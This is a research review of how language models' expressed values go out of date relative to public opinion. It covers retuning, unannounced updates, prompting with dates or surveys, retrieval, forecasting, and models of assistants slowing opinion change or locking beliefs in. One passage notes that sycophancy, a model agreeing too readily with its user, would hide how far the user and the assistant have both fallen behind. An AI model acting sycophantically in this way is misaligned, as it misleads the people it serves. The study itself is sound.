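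Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Among 21 representative models, 11 gave answers that varied less than those of the people in any single country. There is no particular reason to expect one model's repeated answers to vary as much as the answers of thousands of people, so the second result is not very surprising. But a model that always takes the same position can't reproduce a divided public, however recently its developer retuned it.

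The study can't show whether the shifts followed public opinion, because it compared every model with the same survey wave, collected from 2017 to 2022. A model that moved away from that wave might have become less accurate or kept up with a public that had also moved. A fair test would compare each release with polls from the same year. Some of the data on models already exists, since Kaplan cites Naser (2026), which traced moral values across released versions of 14 models.

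Saha and colleagues' results give a little evidence on this question. GPT-5.4's undated estimates matched the newest survey only about as often as those of the older GPT-4o, though the surveys in the study end in 2022.

The wording of a question can also make values appear to change between releases. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave ten recent models the same moral dilemmas in different formats, asking for instance whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it. Let p₁ be how often a model says "yes" to approving, and p₂ how often it says "no" to opposing. Both answers endorse the action, so

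stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1

bias = p₁ − p₂

Suppose an older release says "yes" 60 per cent of the time when asked whether it approves of an action, and "no" 60 per cent of the time when asked whether it opposes it. Its stance is 0.2 and its bias is 0. A newer release says "yes" to approving 80 per cent of the time but "no" to opposing only 40 per cent of the time, so its stance is still 0.2 but its bias is 0.4. A test that asked only about approval would show a 20-point rise in support, when the model had only become more likely to say "yes" to both questions.

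Such biases can be very large. Huang measured −0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning off, where −1 would mean saying "no" to both questions every time. Letting models answer in their own words and having another model classify the decision largely avoided the problem. Comparing releases with opinion polls would need a similar precaution, especially since polls usually offer fixed answers.

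*The Moving Target* evaluates three successive generations of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five tests of trustworthiness. Scores differed between consecutive generations by much more than chance would produce. The tests did not measure moral values as such, but the result is a reason not to assume that a value measured in one release still holds in the next.

### Changes under the same name

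Companies that host models can also replace the version behind a name without a new release, and customers who use that name get the new version automatically. Kaplan describes a study in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found large changes on several tasks between March and June 2023. Huang also reports a change in behaviour while the recorded model name stayed the same.

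Some difference between two tests is normal, because models don't always give the same answer twice. In the comparison of the 2023 versions, repeated tests of the same version gave different answers 2.8 per cent of the time for one model and 7.0 per cent for the other. Huang found 97.5 to 98.8 per cent agreement between repeated tests of Claude models. Researchers can attribute a change in expressed values to an update only if it is larger than this normal variation.

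Unannounced updates could reduce value staleness, since users would get newer attitudes without doing anything, but they also make staleness harder to measure. If a researcher finds that a model's estimate of support for lower immigration fell from 50 to 35 per cent over six months, the developer may have retuned the model, added search results to its input or edited its standing instructions. The researcher could not tell which from the model name alone, and nobody outside the company could repeat the first test.

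### Whose changes does a revision follow?

The developer chooses the raters, writes the rules and decides when to retune. Stańczak and colleagues describe a contract in which the model's designer or user sets the terms and the wider public is not a party. This is partly why they argue for methods that let more of the people affected help set a model's objectives.

A company can still respond to others when it retunes its model. Chen and colleagues mention regulations, cultural norms and newly discovered failures as reasons to correct a model after its first round of post-training. These correspond roughly to pressure from governments, the public and the company's own experience, and a single revision can reflect all three. For instance, a company might change how its model discusses immigration after a wave of complaints. Outsiders might see this as a response to public opinion, but the complaints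 could have come from a small group of customers or from officials.

If developers published dated copies of their rulebooks, outsiders could see whether revisions followed the law or public opinion when the two diverged. For example, the US Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling moved the law in the opposite direction from public opinion. Immigration would be a useful test of how quickly companies revise their rules. To track American opinion between 2020 and 2026, a rule would have had to tighten and then loosen again, and a company that revised its rules every two or three years could have missed both shifts. Developers who sell one model in many countries would also have to choose which country's public to follow, and whether they should follow public opinion at all is a separate question.

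Many developers avoid part of the problem by training models not to take sides on contested issues. If a model declines to give a verdict on immigration, its answer doesn't go out of date when opinion swings. But someone still has to decide which issues are contested, and that judgment can become outdated too. In the United States, a developer could reasonably have treated same-sex marriage as an open question in 1996 and perhaps as settled by 2022. Support has since slipped, so it is harder to say how to treat the question now, or how far support would have to fall before it should count as open again.

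## Can retrieved surveys, a dated prompt or a forecast supply current attitudes?

A retrieved survey can give a model current public opinion to report, but researchers haven't shown that it updates the model's own positions. Naming the year in the prompt makes almost no difference on average, and forecasts can be badly wrong when opinion reverses. All three methods change the model's input rather than its parameters, so they cost far less than retraining, and a developer can withdraw them at any time.

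### Naming the year

The cheapest remedy is to add a date to the question. Saha and colleagues put each question to their six models with a year ("In France, during 2020") and without one. They then calculated

benefit = distance of undated estimate from survey − distance of dated estimate from survey

Naming the year brought 20 to 44 per cent of estimates closer to that year's survey, depending on the model, but a similar share got worse, so on average it made no difference or made estimates slightly worse. Between 11 and 54 per cent of estimates didn't change. When attitudes had shifted little or moderately, naming either the older or the newer year made estimates slightly worse on average in all six models. Naming the older year helped most clearly after a very strong shift, when it improved estimates in all six. Naming the newer year had little effect, however far opinion had moved.

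A likely explanation is that models treat an undated question as a question about roughly the present. Adding a recent year would then add no information, whereas adding 1996 would call for a different answer if attitudes have changed a lot since.

In the study by Daryani and colleagues, naming the country made estimates far more accurate, but adding the year hardly helped. When the prompt included the year of the country's latest survey, the change in how closely estimates matched that survey ranged from −0.005 for Claude (slightly worse) to +0.009 for GPT (slightly better). GPT's typical gain initially appeared larger than chance, but not after the team resampled the countries, and it was only about a tenth of the remaining error. They point out that naming a recent year shouldn't be expected to have a big effect. But the models' undated answers often resembled an older survey, and adding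 the year didn't correct that.

If a date in the prompt can't reliably bring out attitudes from years the training text covers, it can hardly supply attitudes that formed after the cutoff. If a model with a mid-2024 cutoff is told that it is June 2025 and asked how many Americans want less immigration, it could repeat the latest figure it knows, 55 per cent, or extend the trend since 2020 and say about 62 per cent, but Gallup's figure was 30 per cent. The date lets the model work out how old its information is, so it could search for a newer poll or warn the user.

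### Supplying survey results

A prompt can also include real survey data. Liu and colleagues told models to answer as someone from a particular country, then added that country's response distributions for five questions as examples. The table shows how closely the models' answers matched the country's, averaged across eight models, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Prompt | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
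| Question only | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| Instruction to answer as a member of the country | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Instruction and five real distributions | 0.860 | 0.858 |
| Instruction and five distributions, in the country's language | 0.877 | 0.890 |

For China, the five examples improved the match about as much as the instruction had. For Germany, the instruction alone did just as well, and Llama's match was worse with the examples than with the plain question. Perhaps the models already knew more about German opinion, so five more answers added little, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

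This experiment tested the effect of country but not of date. The examples and the questions used for scoring seem to come from the same survey wave, so the results show that a model can infer some Chinese attitudes from other Chinese attitudes of the same period. To test the effect of date, researchers could supply five distributions from a country's 2005 survey, then five from its 2018 survey, and check whether the model's estimates for other questions shifted to match each year's results.

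The remaining error is also large compared with most changes in opinion. With five examples in English, the models were still about 0.14 away from Chinese answers on average. In ChronoCulture, a country's oldest and newest surveys differ by less than 0.10 in 79 per cent of comparisons. A prompt with five examples could therefore bring a model's answers closer to a country's without making them accurate enough to distinguish one decade from another.

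Choosing better examples might reduce the error. *ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025) searches a collection of short value summaries drawn from the World Values Survey and supplies those that match a person's demographic profile. Average accuracy was highest with three summaries. A single summary was too narrow, and five or more added noise. However, the system matches by demographics, not date, so a summary from an old survey could rank as highly as one from a new survey.

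### Where old attitudes can re-enter a search

In retrieval, software searches for documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's input. The developer can update the documents as often as necessary. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) raises the possibility that models with internet access could follow shifts in opinion as they happen, before the next poll is available. But each step of the search can reintroduce old attitudes.

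Retrieval starts with a query, which the model usually writes itself. A model with an old cutoff might therefore search for "immigration poll 2024" in 2026, or use terms that people have since dropped. The user's wording can also skew the results. According to *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), earlier studies found that search engines reinforce political bias after politically charged queries.

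The search then covers only certain sources, which may be slanted. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes a chatbot, built from GPT-5.1, that helped people check news headlines and searched only left-leaning or only right-leaning outlets. Its answers were politically slanted, but the researchers also manipulated how it framed them, so the result doesn't show how much of the slant came from the sources alone. A slant can also be unintentional, since a hospital assistant that searches only the hospital's own guidance will find the attitudes staff held when they wrote it.

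Next, the software ranks the documents, usually by how similar their meaning is to the question. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the policy, so the software can't identify the current one unless it also uses their dates. Opinion polls are even harder to tell apart because pollsters deliberately keep the wording the same. Gallup's immigration reports from June 2024 and June 2025 would get similar scores despite their very different results.

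Using dates helps, but it can also exclude useful evidence. The same paper reports that a system tracking document versions answered 90 per cent of questions correctly on a test of changing documents, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary retrieval. In *HoH* (2025), a test of how outdated information affects retrieval, one method that filtered out old passages also lost many relevant ones. For a question about public opinion, the newest page could easily be a columnist's guess, while the latest proper survey is a year old.

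Finally, the model has to use what it reads. Findings on factual questions are mixed. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) describes earlier work in which models often kept a memorised fact even when the input contradicted it. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that models almost always adopt the contradicting answer when a coherent paragraph supports it. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), conflicting evidence lowered both confidence and accuracy without persuading the model.

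A full report of a new poll resembles the coherent paragraph, so a model would probably accept its figure. If the search finds only the old report, the model would probably accept that outdated figure too. HoH found that models were misled when they had only outdated passages. All of these experiments concerned facts. A poll result is a fact, but the model's own view of immigration is not, so the findings may not apply to it.

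### Reporting an opinion and taking one

Models are better at estimating other people's opinions than at answering as those people would. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, covering 13 countries. They told the model that the user came from a given country, told it to answer as someone from there, or asked it to predict how someone from there would answer. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the models' answers to the survey than a plain question in English did.

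| Model | User is from the country | Answer as someone from the country | Predict how someone there would answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

Asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction produced gains about ten times as large as mentioning where the user lived. The model evidently had information about the country's attitudes that it didn't use when it answered for itself. A developer may want this, since a user in Cairo hasn't necessarily asked for the average Egyptian view. The gains were modest, and the average distance from the survey was still between 0.27 and 0.29 with the prediction prompt. Part of that distance is unavoidable, because the model gave one answer while the survey recorded a spread. If 60 per cent of a country agrees with a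 statement and 40 per cent disagrees, the best single answer is 0.4 away.

Retrieved text can also change the stance of a model's answers. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested four models on 210 controversial questions after adding documents that were accurate but argued only one side. All four models' answers shifted towards that side, and they shifted further as the number of one-sided documents increased. A collection of mostly older articles could plausibly have the same effect, even if every article was accurate when written.

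Yang and colleagues then added a step that gives the model two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, along with an instruction to avoid bias. This brought the average stance close to neutral. It's a sensible protection against manipulation, but a fixed balance keeps the model at the midpoint even when public opinion has moved. If a system supplied two documents for and two against married women taking paid jobs, the subject of the 1936 poll question, it would present as an open debate something that most people now consider settled.

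The temperature setting, which controls how often a model chooses a less probable next word, also affects the answers. *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2026) examines models that answered questions using 1,117 articles about COVID-19 treatments, in which the researchers had identified three ideological ways of discussing the subject. The answers resembled the ideological texts most at moderate temperatures and less at low ones. Two companies could therefore give the same model the same documents and get answers with different slants if they ran it at different temperatures.

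The user's wording also affects the answer. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. When they changed the contested terms, the political premises or the user's stated ideology, the models' positions moved towards the one the prompt conveyed. Someone who still uses the vocabulary of twenty years ago might therefore get an answer that reflects the attitudes of that time, even if the model has been given this year's polls. A stance that a model takes from its input also lasts only as long as that input does, so the next user starts again from the positions the model learned in training.

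Unstated assumptions are the hardest to correct. When a school secretary asks for an enrolment form, nothing in the request prompts a search for attitudes to same-sex parents, so the model could write "mother" and "father" even if the collection contains the latest survey. A developer could add a standing instruction about family forms, but someone has to think of the case first, as with the written rules used in retuning.

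Even if a model retrieves a survey, the results may not be enough to determine how it should respond. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), Yao, Hwang and colleagues recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The participants filled in standard value questionnaires and also said which values should come first in concrete situations, such as family disputes. The questionnaires only weakly predicted these priorities, which could reverse from one topic to another. A national average is probably an even poorer guide to what a person would want in a particular case than that person's own questionnaire.

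I know of no experiment that gives a model an old survey and a new one on the same attitude, then measures the change in its estimate of public opinion, its own view and its help with related tasks. Researchers could easily run one with Gallup's June 2024 and June 2025 results on immigration, supplied in separate conversations. In each, they would ask the model for the share of Americans who want less immigration, for its own view, and for help with something related, such as a leaflet for new arrivals. I expect the first answer to change by about 25 points, the second by less, and the third hardly at all.

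### Forecasting attitudes

If no recent survey exists, a model could extend an older series of results to the present. Ghenis (2026) tried this with the General Social Survey in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, a single-author preprint from February 2026. Ghenis gave models the past results for a question, told them to act as a social scientist in an earlier year, and asked them to predict the percentage in a later survey.

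The larger test used gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model with a September 2021 cutoff. The model predicted the 2024 answers to 16 questions from results up to 2010. Its average error was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for repeating the 2010 result. The predictions were 4.4 points too low on average, mainly because the model underestimated how far attitudes had moved. For example, it predicted that support for legal abortion for any reason would rise from 44 to 46 per cent, but support rose to 60.

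The model's training text covered most of those 14 years, so this was not really a 14-year forecast. The text can't have included the 2024 results, but it may have included results from surveys between 2010 and 2018, as Ghenis acknowledges. The comparison with 2010 is also generous to the model, since anyone working in 2021 could have looked up the 2018 survey. Ghenis lists the 2018 results for five of the 16 questions.

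| Answer | 2010 (%) | 2018 (%) | Model's prediction for 2024 (%) | Actual 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex before marriage is not wrong at all | 53 | 62 | 56 | 65 |
| Too little spending on racial issues | 34 | 56 | 37 | 51 |
| Abortion should be legal for any reason | 44 | 50 | 46 | 60 |
| Favours gun permits | 74 | 72 | 72 | 70 |
| Opposes the death penalty | 32 | 37 | 30 | 40 |

On these five questions, the model's average error was 9.8 points, while repeating the 2018 result would have given an average error of 4.6. Five questions are a small sample, but they suggest that a slightly newer survey is more accurate than a forecast from an old one, and that the model made little use of any later results it had seen.

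The cleaner test used GPT-4o, which has an October 2023 cutoff, and the survey that interviewers conducted between April and December 2024. A model's effective cutoff can differ from its stated one, so *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) treats data as strictly guaranteed to be absent from training only if it was released after the model itself. By that standard, it could not rule out that one Qwen model had seen a German election survey from early 2025, whose results came out a month before the model did. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and the 2024 survey's results late that year, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

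Ghenis reports only two predictions from this test, and both were too high. Acceptance of same-sex relationships had climbed from 11 per cent in 1973 to 62 per cent in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69 per cent for 2024, but the actual figure was 54.7 per cent. Repeating the 2021 result would have about halved the error. For legalising marijuana, the model predicted 73 per cent and the survey found 68.5 per cent. Because the first model mostly underestimated change and GPT-4o overestimated it, a developer couldn't fix the forecasts by always adjusting them in the same direction.

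Some of the fall in acceptance may come from a change in survey method. Interviewers for the General Social Survey worked face to face until 2020, but most people answered the 2022 and 2024 surveys online, where they may be more candid about sensitive subjects. But Gallup's polls also show support for same-sex marriage falling after 2022, so the reversal is probably at least partly real.

The preprint still has some apparent inconsistencies. Its introduction says that language models beat standard statistical forecasts by a factor of 2.2, while the 16-question test shows an improvement of 1.44 over repeating the last result. It also counts 15 correct predictions of the direction of change where its own table marks 14. Overconfidence is a more serious problem for anyone hoping to use such forecasts, because the models' 90 per cent ranges contained the actual result only about 40 to 50 per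 cent of the time. For same-sex relationships in 2024, GPT-4o's range was 66 to 72 per cent, so a chatbot that relied on it would have told users that acceptance was still rising when it had already fallen.

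## How could an outdated model slow changes in public opinion?

An outdated model could slow changes in public opinion by repeatedly drawing people back towards attitudes they are starting to leave. It could also learn from people who had already learned from it, until everyone was too sure of a shared belief to change their minds. Researchers have used equations to work out what would happen in both cases if people responded to language models in particular ways. Experiments and records of real use are needed to find out whether people do respond in those ways.

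The two sets of equations lead to opposite conclusions about retraining a model on its users' conversations. Learning quickly from users keeps opinion moving in one, while learning strongly from users stops it in the other. The two papers use lambda for different quantities, so the formulas below use other letters.

### A person, an assistant and a moving environment

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, treat a person's values as a position that can move. What they call the environment is another position, the values that would suit current conditions best, and it moves as technology, the economy and society change. The person also has a personal AI assistant that keeps a running estimate of their values, based on past conversations. At each step in time,

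change in person = a × (assistant − person) + w × (environment − person)

change in assistant = m × (person − assistant)

Here a is how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards its estimate, w is how quickly the person learns from the environment, and m is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate. The full version adds random changes and the influence of friends.

Suppose the environment moves steadily by one unit per step. After a while, the person and the assistant move at that speed too, each a constant distance behind. The assistant moves by m times its distance from the person, so that distance has to be 1/m, or 10 units at the paper's default rate of 0.1. The environment draws the person forward by w × lag, the assistant holds them back by a/m, and the difference must also come to one unit:

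w × lag − a/m = 1

lag = (a + m) / (m × w)

With the other defaults, a = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the person's values lag the environment by 0.2/0.005, or 40 steps. Without an assistant, they would lag by 20 steps. The assistant's values lag by 50.

| Assistant | Pull (a) | Learning rate (m) | Person's lag (steps) | Assistant's lag (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 20 | – |
| Default | 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 50 |
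| Stronger pull | 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 130 |
| Faster learning | 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 | 26 |
| Slower learning | 0.1 | 0.01 | 220 | 320 |

A step has no fixed length, and Tomašev and colleagues chose the default values for illustration, not from measurements. If a step were a month, the assistant would delay the person by an extra 20 months. At 1.7 points a year, the record pace of growth in American support for same-sex marriage, the delay would leave opinion a little under three points behind where it would otherwise be.

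The delay would also be hard to spot. A pollster would see opinion change more slowly while the delay was growing. After that, opinion would change as fast as it would have without assistants, but each change would come later.

The lag grows if people also learn about the world through the assistant. An extension of the equations replaces a share of what the person perceives of the environment with the assistant's old estimate. If that share is one half, the default lag rises from 40 steps to 90, because the person has a stronger pull to resist and less direct evidence to counter it. An assistant that retrieved current surveys might do the opposite and raise w, but the equations don't include this possibility.

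### If the assistant never updates

The assistant in these equations learns from its user all the time, whereas most language models' parameters stay fixed after release. Tomašev and colleagues don't solve the fully frozen case, but it follows from their equations. Set m to 0 and leave out friends and random changes. The assistant then stays at its starting point while the environment moves away, and the person ends up at a fixed fraction of the distance between them:

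person's speed = w / (a + w) × environment's speed

With the default values, a person with the frozen assistant eventually moves at 0.05/0.15, or one third, of the environment's speed, so they fall further behind at every step. After 200 steps, the environment has moved 200 units. A person without an assistant has moved 180, a person with the default assistant about 160, and a person with the frozen assistant about 64.

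An assistant that learns slowly delays changes in opinion, while one that never learns makes them slower for as long as the person uses it. Real models fall between these cases, because each replacement can start with more recent views if it was trained on newer text. Someone who keeps using the same model for years is closer to the second case.

Fixed rules can have a similar effect on an assistant that otherwise learns. Tomašev and colleagues add a set of developer-written values that never change and pull on the assistant with strength c. They describe the result as a permanent pull on everybody towards the developer's values, not as a slowdown. That is right for the still environment they analyse, but if the environment keeps moving, the same equations give

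person's speed = w / (w + a × c/(m + c)) × environment's speed

If c equals the default m of 0.1, people's opinions change half as fast as the environment does. Learning from users therefore doesn't fully make up for rules that nobody revises.

So far the environment has moved independently of people, which is unrealistic for social norms, since people's own values help to set them. In another extension, laws and institutions also drift towards what people currently think, at a rate k. The whole society then moves at

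speed = outside speed / (1 + (k/w) × (1 + a/m))

where the outside speed is how fast the environment would move if people's values had no influence on it. With k at 0.05, society moves at half that speed without assistants and at a third with the default assistant. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", because the assistant slows people and people slow the institutions they learn from.

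If m is 0, the formula gives a speed of zero. The environment stops after moving as far as it would otherwise have moved in 30 steps, and people's values stop after a third of that distance. This is the only version of the equations in which change stops for good, so it comes closest to lock-in. This case requires everyone to use the same kind of frozen assistant indefinitely.

### Sudden shifts and the trust trap

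Opinion can also swing within a year, as attitudes to immigration have. Tomašev and colleagues simulated sudden shifts with 1,000 pairs of people and assistants, whose values varied along 60 dimensions. They measured utility, or how well the values of people and their assistants suit the environment. After abruptly moving the environment by 0.8 units, on dimensions that run from −1 to 1, they counted the steps until people's average utility returned to 90 per cent of its earlier level.

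Recovery took longer when the pull was stronger, and much longer when a was above 0.25 and m was below 0.1. A separate run moved the environment by 1.5 units at step 30 and stopped at step 150. People with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with a pull of 0.5 seemed stuck at their old values.

"Trapped" is probably too strong, because the paper includes a proof that the effect of any single shift fades as long as all the parameters are positive. The table shows how long this takes when the equations are applied to one sudden shift, again without friends or random changes and with w at 0.05.

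| Pull (a) | Learning rate (m) | Steps to close half the gap | Steps to close nine tenths | Gap left after 120 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 14 | 46 | under 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 25 | 98 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 80 | 287 | 37 |
| 0.1 | 0 | never | never | 67 |

When the simulation ended, 120 steps after the shift, people with the strong pull were recovering very slowly and would still have had more than a third of the way to go. Only the frozen assistant in the last row holds people back permanently.

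People might be expected to abandon an assistant that holds them back, but the equations give them little reason to. The probability that someone uses their assistant depends on how close its estimate is to their own values, not on how well either suits the environment:

probability of use = exp(−5 × gap²)

During steady change, the gap between person and assistant is 1/m steps, regardless of the pull. Raising the pull, a, from 0.1 to 0.5 triples the person's lag from 40 steps to 120 but leaves the gap at 10. If the environment kept moving in one direction at the default speed of 0.002 units per step, the gap would be 0.02 units and the person would use the assistant with a probability of 99.8 per cent. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because people keep trusting an assistant that agrees with them while both fall behind. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user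 too readily, would make the gap even harder to notice.

In these equations, however, the pull is the same for someone who never opens the assistant as for someone who uses it all day. Use only determines how many of the person's tasks the assistant carries out according to its older estimate. The trust trap therefore explains why people would delegate tasks to an outdated assistant, but not why their values would lag. The paper mentions a general form in which influence depends on use, and simulations with that form would be a better test.

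The proposed remedy is an assistant that influences its user less when the user falls behind the environment. In the simulations, this worked best when the assistant also learned faster during the shift. If only its influence weakened, the assistant's estimate stayed near the old values and drew the person back once that influence returned to normal. However, the assistant would need to know where the environment was, which amounts to knowing which new values people ought to adopt. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real system would have to rely on indirect signals.

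### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people and one chatbot, all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making their own imperfect measurements. The chatbot combines everyone's beliefs into an estimate, which each person then combines with their own measurements.

The user and the chatbot each mistakenly treat the other as an independent source. Suppose a user measures 7 and the chatbot includes that measurement in its estimate. When the user reads the estimate, they take it as confirmation and become more confident. The chatbot then learns from the more confident user and becomes more confident too, although nobody has measured anything new.

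Let x be the weight that the chatbot gives each person's belief and y the weight that each person gives the chatbot's. A weight of 1 means as much trust as in one's own evidence. The group has N members, including the chatbot, so there are N − 1 people. If each person's confidence rises by one unit, the chatbot's rises by (N − 1) × x, and each person then gets back y times that amount. The group locks in a belief if

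(N − 1) × x × y > 1

Below 1, the echo fades and the estimates approach the true value. Above 1, confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add to it only at a steady rate. Each person's own measurements would still average out to the right answer, but they soon have very little effect on what the person believes.

Lock-in requires the product of the group size and the two weights to exceed 1. With 100 people and one chatbot, weights of 0.1 give exactly 1 (100 × 0.1 × 0.1), and weights of 0.11 give 1.21. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 numerical simulations at each of three values of this product. At 0.9, the group's estimates converged on the truth. At 1.0, they still tended towards it, but with too much confidence. At 1.1, every run settled on a wrong value.

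Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, because people and the chatbot could each discount the other's beliefs almost tenfold and their beliefs would still lock in. The condition looks stricter if the chatbot averages its users' beliefs instead of adding up their confidence. Averaging 100 people means giving each a weight of 0.01, so the condition becomes y > 1, and each person would have to trust the chatbot more than their own evidence. The result for large groups therefore depends heavily on how training turns many people's opinions into one model's confidence, which the equations don't describe. Qiu and colleagues do say that people tend to trust each source less as a group gets larger.

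A "false" belief here means only that the group never reaches exactly the right value. If 100 people each measured once and the group locked in their average, the typical error would be a tenth of one person's. For public opinion, the size of the error matters less than the group's inability to respond to new evidence. The equations keep the quantity fixed, but if it began to change after lock-in, the group would hardly notice.

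### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the numbers with opinions written in plain language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people and an "authority" whom they consulted. The topics came from posts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them:

- whether public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump's election in 2016
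- whether population decline is good for future generations
- whether Citizens United, a Supreme Court ruling on political spending, was the worst thing to happen to American politics
- whether people will remember Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a Supreme Court justice, as having failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis

In each round, the authority saw the group's opinions and stated one of its own, and each simulated person then updated theirs. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored every opinion from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions. On all four topics, the group's opinions became less diverse and ended up around 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg topic, opinions began in two camps with an average near the middle, and after 200 rounds they were tightly clustered. The team reports the same pattern across eight runs.

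The instructions probably contributed to this. They told the simulated people that the authority had expertise, and told them to take an "unambiguous stance" and not to call the issue complex, which would discourage them from staying near the middle. In the exchanges printed in the paper, the level of trust ranges from "slightly elevated" to "moderately high". The simulated people also received no new evidence between rounds, so they had little reason to change their views except the authority's opinion.

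The paper doesn't describe a comparison run in which the authority's opinion stayed fixed. Such a run would show how much of the convergence came from the feedback and how much came from 100 copies of one model repeatedly consulting a source they were told to trust. It would also represent a frozen model, which doesn't learn from its users.

Qiu and colleagues disclose an earlier simulation that turned out to be misleading. In that design, simulated users and a tutor shared a list of 100 statements, and any statement that fell off the bottom disappeared. In two of three runs, a single topic took over the list, research integrity in one and a part of the brain called the thalamus in the other. This stopped happening when the team removed the limit on the list's length, so they discarded the design.

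### Why the two sets of equations disagree

In the equations of Tomašev and colleagues, m is higher for a chatbot that learns more from its users, and raising m from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the person's extra lag from 20 steps to 4. In the equations of Qiu and colleagues, x is higher for such a chatbot. For a group of 100 people with y at 0.1, raising x from 0.09 to 0.12 increases the product of group size, x and y from 0.9 to 1.2, which is past the threshold for lock-in.

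The key difference is what happens when the chatbot agrees with someone. For Tomašev and colleagues, agreement has no effect. The pull is a × (assistant − person), which is zero when the two match, so fast learning is harmless and removes the drag. For Qiu and colleagues, agreement counts as fresh evidence and makes the person more confident, so fast learning is harmful because it produces more agreement.

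The lag and feedback equations also differ in how people respond to the world. In the lag equations, a person always gives the environment the same weight, w, however settled their views are, so they can always catch up eventually. In the feedback equations, new evidence gets less weight as a person's confidence grows, so they may never catch up.

In Tomašev and colleagues' model, each person has a separate assistant, so one user's views don't reach another through the software. Qiu and colleagues instead model one chatbot that pools everyone's beliefs. An extension of the lag equations weakens the separation between users by letting assistants learn from each other's output. The assistants of two people who never meet can then become more like each other than like their own users.

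Updating a chatbot slowly does no harm in the feedback equations because the quantity that people estimate never changes. The lag equations leave out any buildup of confidence, so updating fast does no harm in them. A developer has to deal with both a quantity that changes and confidence that can build up, so the best rate of retraining probably lies somewhere between the extremes, but neither paper's equations can be used to find it.

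*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for slower updating. In its model, people listen to one another and to an AI system trained on the population's beliefs. Even without AI, groups that mostly listen to their own members give some people's information too much weight. A system that updates quickly absorbs this distortion and feeds it back. The main result is that some range of training weights reliably improves on having no AI, across different social networks and levels of use, when updating is slow enough but not when it is too fast. But this model also has a fixed true answer, so it can't show what harm slow updating would do when attitudes are changing.

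### What this means for retraining on conversations

Conversations with users help to update a model only if users bring new information to them. Suppose a chatbot trained in June 2024 tells people that 55 per cent of Americans want less immigration. A year later, some users mention that they have changed their minds, which would help to shorten the model's lag behind public opinion. Others repeat the 55 per cent figure because the chatbot gave it to them. If the developer retrains the model on both groups' messages, the second group's will look like independent confirmation of the old figure, even though the share has fallen to 30 per cent.

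A developer could reduce the double counting while still letting the model learn that attitudes have changed. It could learn from what users say before the chatbot gives its view and ignore any agreement that follows. It could also average users' opinions, so that a large number of users doesn't create false certainty, or rely on surveys of people who rarely use the product. None of these steps removes the double counting completely, because a user's opening message may reflect an earlier conversation with the chatbot, and people who never use the chatbot may have friends who do.

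A model that stays frozen throughout its service life poses almost no feedback risk during that time, because x is 0. The main concern is then the drag that Tomašev and colleagues describe. The feedback loop can close only when the developer trains a successor on text or conversations that the old model influenced.

### How well do the assumptions hold?

The lag equations assume that the new norm is always better. Utility depends only on distance from the environment and falls as that distance grows, so any delay counts as a loss. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and accept that attachment to older values might protect people during a harmful shift, such as the erosion of human rights.

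The equations also show how an assistant could dampen a temporary swing in opinion. Suppose the environment jumps to a new position and returns after 12 steps. By then, a person without an assistant has moved 45 per cent of the way to the new position, compared with 33 per cent for a person with the default assistant and 28 per cent for a person with a frozen assistant. American attitudes to immigration shifted and then returned in a similar way between 2020 and 2026. An assistant that slowed changes in opinion would have made that swing smaller, which some people would welcome and others would see as interference.

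Qiu and colleagues instead assume that there is a true answer. This suits a question such as how many people a policy would affect, but not whether a married woman should take a paid job, which can't be measured in the same way. For values, the equations can still describe a group that loses diversity and refuses to change, but it is no longer clear what it would mean for the group to end up with a false belief. The four simulated topics were matters of opinion, so the simulations could show that views converged but not that they were wrong.

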